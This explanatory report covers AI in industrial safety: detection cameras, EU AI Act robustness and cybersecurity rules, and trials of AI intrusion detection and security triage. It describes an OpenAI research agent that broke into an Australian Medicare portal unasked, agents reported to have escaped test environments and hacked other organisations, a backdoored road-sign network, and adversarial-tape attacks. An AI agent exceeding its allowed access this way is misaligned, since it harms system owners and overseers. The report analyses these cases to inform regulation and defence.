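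The 50% is also unlikely to refer to injuries, because the time span is too short. A site with 200 workers and three injuries per 100 workers a year has six injuries a year, which is too few to measure a halving in a few weeks. The figure more likely refers to alerts or near misses, which are frequent enough to show a change in that time. Fewer near misses probably mean fewer injuries, but alerts also fall when someone makes the camera less sensitive, production slows, or workers learn to walk where the camera cannot see them.

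Comparing injuries before and after installation can make the cameras look more effective than they are, because companies often buy safety equipment after a bad year. If a site that averages six injuries a year has ten, installs cameras and then returns to six, injuries have fallen by 40% although the cameras did nothing. A company or insurer with many similar sites could avoid this problem by installing cameras at a randomly chosen half first and using the other half as a control group. It could then compare the two groups' injuries using medical or insurance records.

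Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of injuries at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to record about 47 injuries at the sites without cameras and 24 at the sites with them. If machines injure one person per site every five years without cameras, the trial would have to run for a year at 235 sites in each group. A single factory could not do this, but a large insurer might, and it would have a financial interest in the result.

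It is more obvious how driverless mine trucks could reduce injuries, because there is no driver in the cab to hurt. As with empty robotaxis, injuries would fall even if the trucks collided as often as before. If a mine also keeps people and other vehicles off the haul roads when it automates, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the AI's effect. A fairer study would compare automated mines with similar conventional ones and report collisions per hour of driving separately from injuries. It should count injuries to everybody on the site, including mechanics and people who recover stopped trucks. Mine operators and truck makers hold most of the data needed for such a study, so outsiders depend on them to publish it.

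The safety case for predictive maintenance is less direct. A model uses vibration or temperature readings to forecast when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. This could prevent injuries from breaking parts and from hurried repairs inside jammed machines, but studies that measure only forecasting accuracy or lost production hours do not show whether injuries fall. Replacing parts early can also expose mechanics to the machine more often. Studies should therefore compare yearly injuries among both operators and mechanics at plants with and without the system.

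### Monitoring that harms workers

Cameras used to detect danger also record the people working nearby. According to Technický týdeník, NeuraSmart can check whether workers are wearing protective equipment, detect when someone has fainted, and recognise whether only trained staff are operating high-voltage equipment. Managers could use the same images to discipline individuals or time their breaks. Constant observation may make workers more stressed, and if near misses count against them, they have a reason to hide those incidents from the people trying to prevent more.

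Stopping a machine requires much less information than supervising a worker. The system has to detect that a person is in the zone without identifying them, and it can process the images on the camera and delete them at once. This answers the objection to filming workers better than the argument that a crushed hand is worse than being filmed, which holds only if the camera prevents injuries, the claim with the weakest evidence.

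If the camera deleted all its footage, investigators would lose recordings that can show why it missed someone. The system could keep a few seconds around each stop or reported near miss, blur the faces, and give access to safety staff and workers' representatives but not to line managers. High-voltage work is harder because the camera has to distinguish trained staff from everyone else. A key or badge that unlocks the equipment could make that distinction without filming anyone.

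## The EU AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements

EU machinery law must include requirements taken from the AI Act by August 2028, so the maker of an AI camera that guards a press will soon have to meet legal requirements for the AI itself. The Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems, those in categories where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it gives no figure for any of them. Standards bodies are still writing most of the documents that should help companies decide what is appropriate. In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirements by a year or more.

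### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 contains the general duty and adds that a system must perform consistently throughout its life. A camera could therefore fail this requirement two years after its sale, for example if the factory switches to uniforms that were rare in the training data. Paragraph 2 asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and puts no duty on companies.

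Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and by which metrics. Buyers of person detectors could use this information, since Invanta did not give a miss rate when it announced its certified camera. But a company may pick a flattering metric. Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames and people appear in 100 of them. A model that never detects anybody is right about the other 9,900 frames, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every person.

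The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which sets out what standards bodies should write, is meant to prevent this. It defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and treats the share of correct answers as one of several possible measures. For a press, the share of approaches that the system misses would be more useful.

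Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or around it. Taken literally, this requirement has no upper limit, because a company can nearly always add another sensor. A court would probably read it together with "appropriate" in paragraph 1. Paragraph 4 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a light curtain that works independently of the camera would be one such measure.

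The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they are sold. For example, a model might choose which pumps mechanics inspect in two groups, A and B, where 10% of the pumps in each group are faulty. If it sends mechanics to 80 pumps in group A and 20 in group B, they might find eight faults in A and two in B. A model that learns from the number of faults would then treat group A as four times less reliable and keep sending most inspections there, while faults in group B go unnoticed. Companies must eliminate or reduce such loops as far as possible, and here they could use fault rates, which are the same for both groups, and inspect some pumps at random. ISO/IEC's guidance on functional safety is stricter and doesn't allow AI that is part of a safety function to learn during use.

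### The attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change the systems' use, output or performance. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against several kinds of AI-specific attack.

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned partly from its conversations. Users sent it racist messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In some cases, Tay had only repeated what users told it to repeat.

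Model poisoning targets a ready-made component that a developer builds on. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a network to read stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs. They then retrained the network on Swedish road signs, as a customer might. The hidden weakness survived. A customer who tested only ordinary signs would have found nothing wrong, but the sticker reduced the new network's accuracy by 25% on average.

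Adversarial examples alter a model's input rather than the model itself. Researchers at the security company McAfee reported in 2020 that they had stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control.

A confidentiality attack extracts information about the model or its training data. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to print passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details. For a safety device, theft of the model may be more dangerous, because an attacker with a copy can search for adversarial examples without anyone noticing.

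The list ends with "model flaws", a phrase broad enough to cover weaknesses unknown when the Act was written. The list does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, but this arguably falls under its category of inputs designed to cause a mistake.

### Standards in place of thresholds

The Act leaves technical detail to European technical standards known as harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited one of these in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Companies may choose another method, but must then show that it meets the requirements. The Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas. Three of these areas, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, correspond to Article 15.

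| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, out for comment since May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft |

EN 18286, the first of these standards, supports Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work, keeps documents and controls changes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it promises that it "changes everything". Better procedures might well have helped Uber before the Tempe accident, but a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a detector that misses kneeling workers. The presumption of compliance also depends on the standard being cited in the Official Journal, not just published.

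CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify an acceptable level either. Suppose one manufacturer lets its person-detection camera miss one approach in 1,000, and another allows one in a million. Both could follow the draft if they can justify their criteria, although the first allows a thousand times as many misses.

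The Act sensibly sets no single figure, since it covers software that ranks job applicants as well as devices that stop machines, and no miss rate makes sense for both. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientific service, therefore expects standards to define how companies choose and justify their metrics and thresholds. More specific standards could add figures for narrower groups of products. Machine safety already has such figures in its safety integrity levels, and the maker of a press detector would struggle to justify a weaker limit than the one for a light curtain doing the same job.

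The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is more concrete. For each kind of attack, it has separate sections on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. The measures against poisoned training data in a person detector might look as follows.

| Step | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can add photographs to the training set |
| Detect | Look for groups of photographs with unusual labels |
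| Respond | Stop training and go back to an earlier version of the model |
| Resolve | Remove the altered photographs and retrain |
| Control | Keep a light beam that stops the press whatever the model's output |

The last step matters most for safety, because it works even if nobody notices the attack. The draft also covers adversarial testing, including what testers should assume the attacker knows, and has a separate section on threats to generative models. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the company may use another and justify its choice in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is necessary because defences keep changing, but it makes the quality of the justification crucial, so someone competent has to check it.

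### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and had to revise its request once the text was final. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. In June 2025 the Commission set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for formal comment more than eight months after that deadline.

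Part of the delay arose because standards bodies decide by consensus, and the Commission wanted small companies and public-interest groups to take part as well as large firms. The Joint Research Centre reports that participants struggled to agree even on which new documents to write and what these should cover.

Adopting existing international standards would have been faster, but many of them protect the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the AI might harm. Under a standard about risks to a bank, wrongly refusing a loan could count as a minor error because the bank may lose little money, even though the error matters a great deal to the applicant. The Commission therefore told CEN and CENELEC not to rely on international standards unless they fit the purpose of the Act.

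### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk systems would have had to comply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

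The regulation also clarified what counts as a safety component, the term that decides whether much industrial AI is high-risk. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure can endanger people or property. The new text adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines that purpose. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, do not count.

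The legislators wanted to stop the high-risk category from growing too wide, but the new wording clarifies the definition of a safety component more than it narrows it. They kept the definition's second alternative and added a paragraph confirming that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore cannot avoid the requirements just by describing a dangerous system as a convenience.

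The rules for machinery changed more. The Act has two lists of product laws, and Article 15 does not apply directly to products covered by the second. That list already included cars and aircraft, and the 2026 regulation added machinery. The Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. They will have one main law to follow, but the level of protection will depend on how faithfully the Commission transfers the requirements.

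The regulation corrected an omission for aviation by obliging the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain further aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA has been preparing rules of this kind. The regulation's wording on aviation is weaker than for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the requirements, and it sets no deadline.

Many products with software also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products whose main requirements apply from December 2027. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule already existed, and the 2026 regulation repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule spares companies a second assessment, but only for requirements covered by their declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer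 that had checked passwords and software updates but never considered poisoned training data should not be able to use it. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness against accidental errors.

### The arguments about delay

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing the lack of standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Without standards and guidance, companies would have had to guess what level of robustness was appropriate, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same product differently. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers and engineers to manage that uncertainty than small ones. Existing law still applies in the meantime, so selling a press with a defective guard remains illegal.

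However, the delay exposes people for longer to systems that nobody has had to test against these requirements. Companies can also meet several of the duties without a finished standard, such as keeping logs, stating a system's accuracy and looking for poisoned data. The EU could have applied these duties on the original dates and postponed only the formal assessment. The delay may also remove the pressure to finish the standards, which had already missed their deadlines.

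The transitional rule is a stronger objection. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a company that makes systems to keep the pressure in water pipes within safe limits could sell the first unit of a design in November 2027 and still be selling that design in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a privately owned water company might use the old design for much longer.

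The rule can also discourage improvements. If the company discovers that its system responds badly to frozen pipes, a substantial redesign could subject the system to the full requirements, so leaving the fault alone would be cheaper. The EU could reduce this problem by setting a date by which all systems must comply, as it did for those used by public authorities.

The case for delay seems convincing for assessments that need standards and qualified assessors. It is much weaker for basic duties such as logging, and it does not justify an open-ended exemption for older designs.

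### A press, a pump and an agent

The detector that stops a press is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. To be high-risk, it must also belong to a product that must have an outside assessment under the relevant law. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires this assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network with fixed weights does not obviously evolve in this sense.

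If it does not, the manufacturer may be able to do its own assessment of the camera by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, though the standards for trained detectors are unfinished. The camera would probably be high-risk either way, because under the 2026 regulation manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can keep using self-assessment where product law offers it. Article 15's requirements will apply to the camera through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

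A maintenance predictor is harder to classify. If a model wrongly forecasts when a conveyor motor will wear out, the conveyor stops and the factory loses some production, so the model is not a safety component. But if a company uses the same model for a crane's brake and cancels regular inspections because it trusts the forecasts, the crane could drop a load on somebody if the model missed a fault. The model's failure would then endanger people, which fits the second alternative in the definition.

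The same software can be high-risk or not, depending on the machine and whether anyone still inspects it. A provider can try to stay out of the high-risk category by instructing customers to keep their inspections. If a customer ignores this and gives the system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the Act can treat the customer as the provider, with all the provider's duties. Many maintenance departments probably don't know this. The requirements would also apply earlier, from December 2027, to a predictor that serves as a safety component in a public water supply.

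A general-purpose agent is a program built on a large AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by searching websites and running code. It has no single intended purpose, and researching public spending is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 does not apply to it by default. Article 15 would apply if a company used the agent as a safety component in a system that controls water pumps. Otherwise, the relevant duties are those for the underlying model. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not postpone them.

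### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent with internet access broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found that the Medicare portal would run commands sent through its public reporting page without an account or password. The agent listed files on the server, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement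 that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, or had kept its access.

The portal had an ordinary security flaw that a human attacker could also have exploited. The attack was unusual because nobody had asked for it. The agent broke into a server while pursuing a harmless task, so a filter that blocks malicious requests from users would not have helped. Restricting the agent's access to approved websites might have helped.

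| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and security officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

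OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily check. The government then took more than a week to pass the news to its leaders. These delays were avoidable but account for only nine of the 92 days. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. The prime minister's complaint in Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, is about this late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

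If the portal had belonged to an EU government, Article 15 would not have protected it. The agent that attacked it was not a high-risk system, and paragraph 5 covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by them. It is less clear whether other duties would have applied.

| Duty | Would it have applied in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15 | No |
| Reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems | No |
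| Assessing and reducing large-scale risks from the most capable models | Possibly, depending on the exemption for research |
| Reporting serious incidents with those models to the AI Office | Uncertain, because the harm may have been too small |
| Telling the owner of the portal | No such duty in the AI Act |

The research exemption matters because OpenAI was running the agent internally. The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as planned trials of a product, which this was not, even though the agent affected the real world by reaching a live government server. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

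The Commission may soon have to answer that question. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027. They would concern breaches of other organisations that summer, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to the report, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. Fines can be up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission gained the power to impose them on 2 August 2026, after the Medicare breach but before OpenAI's email to the agency.

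The breach also probably would not have counted as a serious incident, since it involved a test file and some copied program settings. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's own reporting to the EU has been uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the company sent the Commission an incident report about agents that took over a German website. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU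 AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A reporting threshold based on harm works poorly for agents, though it makes sense for faulty products. An agent that enters a government server and happens to do little damage has still shown that it can get in, and the next agent may find patient records. Regulators could require a report whenever an agent gains access to a system without permission, whatever it does there.

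They should also require the company to tell the system's owner directly and immediately. EU cybersecurity law already requires many public bodies to warn the authorities about a significant incident within 24 hours, but the 24 hours start only when the body becomes aware of the incident. Services Australia became aware on day 84, and until then anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

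## Detecting attacks: a water-plant test bed and trials with security analysts

Services Australia learned that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it twelve weeks later. Defenders can use AI to detect intruders. In a waterworks or factory, a model can learn how the equipment normally behaves and raise an alarm when it deviates. In an office network, a language model can help security analysts decide which alerts are real attacks. Many published results for industrial detectors relied on a scoring rule so lenient that random alarms could outscore the detectors. Trials with analysts found large time savings, but in a Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed more of the attacks it had wrongly cleared.

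### The SWaT test bed

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working plant for security research at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It cleans 5 gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*). It has 51 sensors and actuators. The sensors measure flow, pressure, tank levels and similar properties, and the actuators are mostly pumps and valves. Small industrial computers read the sensors and switch the pumps on and off. Computers that monitor and control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT).

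In December 2015 the researchers ran the plant continuously for 11 days and recorded every instrument once a second. They ran it without attacks for seven days and attacked it during the other four. In most attacks, they intercepted messages on the plant's network and replaced sensor readings before these reached the controllers. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single instrument, four targeted several instruments in one stage, and six spanned more than one stage. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the centre that runs the plant, reports 41 attacks rather than 36.

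One attack was meant to make the raw-water tank overflow. The researchers switched off the pump that empties it and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The plant took nearly two hours to stabilise afterwards. In another attack, they raised the reported level of a later tank to 1,100 mm. The false reading indicated too much water, so the controller kept pumping water out although the tank was running low. Given enough time, this could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

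The researchers assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, so the data show whether a detector picks up the physical effects of an attack, but not how hard it would be to break in.

### From a prediction error to an alarm

Real attacks on plants are rare, so most detectors train only on data from normal operation. They learn to predict each reading from earlier readings and those of other instruments, and they flag any reading that differs greatly from the prediction.

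Suppose the raw-water tank has a floor area of one square metre, 19 litres flow in each minute and the pump is off. The level should rise by 19 mm a minute. If an attacker holds the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes, a detector that adds up the inflow will predict a level of 928 mm, which is 228 mm above the reported level. A detector that predicts only one second ahead from the last reported level will predict a rise of 0.3 mm, which is easily lost in sensor noise. It would probably miss the attack unless it also added up its errors over time.

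Some readings are harder to predict than others, so detectors usually scale the errors. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use a score that, for a single instrument, comes to

½ × ((error − average normal error) ÷ normal spread of errors)².

If normal errors average zero, an error of 10 mm scores 12.5 when their spread is 2 mm, but only 0.5 when their spread is 10 mm. With many instruments, the score also accounts for errors that normally occur together.

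The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, describes a detector of the same name whose threshold is above 99% of the scores in a validation set. Such a threshold flags about 1% of normal readings by design, as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did when the developers set the threshold.

Shi and colleagues tested five detectors on SWaT, with thresholds based on the normal training data. Four of them flagged 78% to 80% of the normal readings in the later test period. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the physical process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. This is a clear case of distribution shift within an 11-day recording. In a plant that runs for years, worn pumps, replaced sensors and changes in demand can also shift the data.

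One remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal behaviour, but a long attack can then be absorbed into that model. Shi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen moment of attack scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For GeCo on SWaT, updating reduced this from 89% to 52%, barely better than guessing. Across 15 combinations of detector and data set, the average was 75% without updates, 76% with constant updates and 81% with updates only where errors had stayed high for a long time. The researchers applied this last policy after seeing the whole recording, which an operator cannot do.

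### How random alarms got a score of 0.96

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged readings that really belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Many papers first apply a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule gives it credit for the entire attack. This makes sense because an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. But the rule increases the number of correct alarms without changing the number of false ones.

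A recording of 100,000 seconds might include 20 attacks of ten minutes each. A useless detector that flags one second in 100 at random would still get full credit for nearly every attack, because the chance that it flags nothing in ten minutes is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 400.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds credited, out of 12,000 | 120 | About 11,970 |
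| Normal seconds flagged | 880 | 880 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | Almost 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found the same effect on the real SWaT data.

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer, a neural network | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN, which looks for unusual stretches of data | 0.934 | 0.217 |
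| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| GDN, a neural network | 0.866 | 0.810 |

The random detector scored highest with point adjustment. Without point adjustment, it scored about the same as an alarm that is always on, and the best method was principal component analysis, which looks for simple linear patterns and is much older than modern neural networks. Sarfraz and colleagues also replaced several trained networks with linear approximations and got nearly the same scores, so the extra complexity had added very little.

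Even the results in the right-hand column make the detectors look better than they are, because the researchers followed common practice and chose each threshold after seeing the test data. They also argue that the field should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable.

Newer scoring rules are harder to fool. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with random detectors on six other benchmarks, and none of the rules failed when the detector had a single attempt. But one popular rule became easy to exploit when a researcher could report the best of just three random attempts. Researchers should therefore report how many versions they tried.

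Recent SWaT results still vary widely. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.926 to 0.975 for five standard networks, including 0.959 for a transformer. Sarfraz and colleagues got 0.787 from a simple transformer without point adjustment and 0.854 with it. Differences in data preparation, thresholds and scoring can matter as much as the network, so a ranking that combines results from different papers means little. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, a related test bed for water distribution.

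### What a false-alarm rate means in a control room

A detector that checks a plant once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings, that is

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one every 17 minutes. To bring this down to one a month, it could flag no more than one normal reading in 2.6 million.

An F1 score can hide this problem when attacks are common in the test data. The digital-twin detector's F1 of 0.832 and recall of 0.766 imply a precision of about 91%. If attacks made up 12% of the test readings, as they did for Sarfraz and colleagues, the detector flagged about 1% of the normal readings. At one check a second, that would be roughly 900 false alarms a day. In a plant under attack for one hour a year, fewer than one in 100 alarms would be correct.

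Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. With one check per second, waiting for three adds only two seconds. But false flags are not independent, because cleaning a filter or starting a pump can upset the readings for minutes and produce a long run of them. If they were independent and occurred in 0.1% of checks, three in a row would happen about once in 32 years. Counting each run as one alarm helps, though somebody still has to find out what caused it.

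Long recordings of normal operation are the best way to measure false alarms. In December 2023, iTrust ran SWaT and WADI for 105 hours without attacks. A detector that raised no alarms during that run could still average one false alarm every 35 hours, by the rule of three.

iTrust also holds exercises in which participants attack SWaT while detectors are watching, as it describes in iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)*. These are more realistic than replaying a recording, because an attacker can react to what happens. But the 2019 exercise ran the plant for eight hours a day on four days, which is far too short to measure false alarms. A trial in a working plant would have to last for months and report every alarm, including those that operators dismissed.

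### A randomised trial with phishing emails

Security analysts also face large numbers of alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. They usually work in a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's networks and decides which alerts need a closer look.

The early evidence on AI assistants came from companies that had chosen to use them. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that organisations resolved incidents 30% faster, relative to a comparison group, three months after adopting Microsoft Security Copilot. They acknowledged that other differences between the groups could have contributed.

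A randomised trial largely avoids this problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of its own AI agent with 167 analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group had no help, and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. A third group got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

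The agent had judged every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email it had judged malicious. Bono then calculated how the analysts would do if, as in the actual product, nobody reviewed the emails the agent had cleared.

| | No agent | Agent that is always right | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
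|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no agent | 1 | 6.5 times | 5 times |

The speed gain is large even with the weaker agent, and about four fifths of it comes from skipping the cleared emails. The effect on protection is less certain. Recall was lower with the weaker agent than with no agent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

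When analysts checked the agent's verdicts, which included planted mistakes, they missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. They were more careful when it called an email malicious, and were not significantly more likely than the other group to judge an email malicious when the agent had wrongly flagged it.

Analysts can catch some of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly clears. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent wrongly clears 24. All 24 get through if nobody reviews the cleared emails, about 11 if analysts review them with the agent's verdicts, and about four if analysts judge them without its help. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent, but this doesn't quite follow. The good reason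 to skip these emails is that it saves time. A company could still give analysts a small random sample of them, without the verdicts, to find out how often the agent is wrong.

Other controlled studies found benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators who manage access rules were 48% more accurate with an AI agent and 43% faster at the same accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the administrators relied too much on the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using a product from Dropzone AI finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The 148 security professionals who took part (Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*) investigated two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins (Cloud Security Alliance's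 *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency*). Two alerts are a narrow basis for claims about a job that involves hundreds of kinds of alert.

### An assistant in a university's security centre

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant based on a language model in a university's working security centre. Two doctoral students joined the centre as analysts, built the assistant and offered it to experienced colleagues. It gathered evidence from the centre's systems and drafted a report, and the analyst decided what to do. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

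The analysts used at least part of the draft in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%. The assistant often expressed too much uncertainty. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Many involved a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is common among students who run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool that could provide that information.

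Analysts hardly used the assistant until the researchers made it attach screenshots of the web pages it had consulted. In the final four weeks, the centre used it for 48% of tickets. The screenshots let analysts check claims without repeating the search, and the model could not invent them because it produced only text. The model did once invent a web address that appeared in none of its sources. An analyst found the error by asking where the address had come from.

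Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the analysts themselves estimated how long tickets used to take and chose which ones to give the assistant. The study had no independent check of the final verdicts, so it shows that analysts found the assistant useful but not that they caught more attacks.

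### Agents that decide alone

If analysts often accept an AI's verdict, the AI's accuracy without their help matters. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The agents could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or passing it to a person. Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 alerts that belonged to an attack.

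The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they had searched in the wrong place. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

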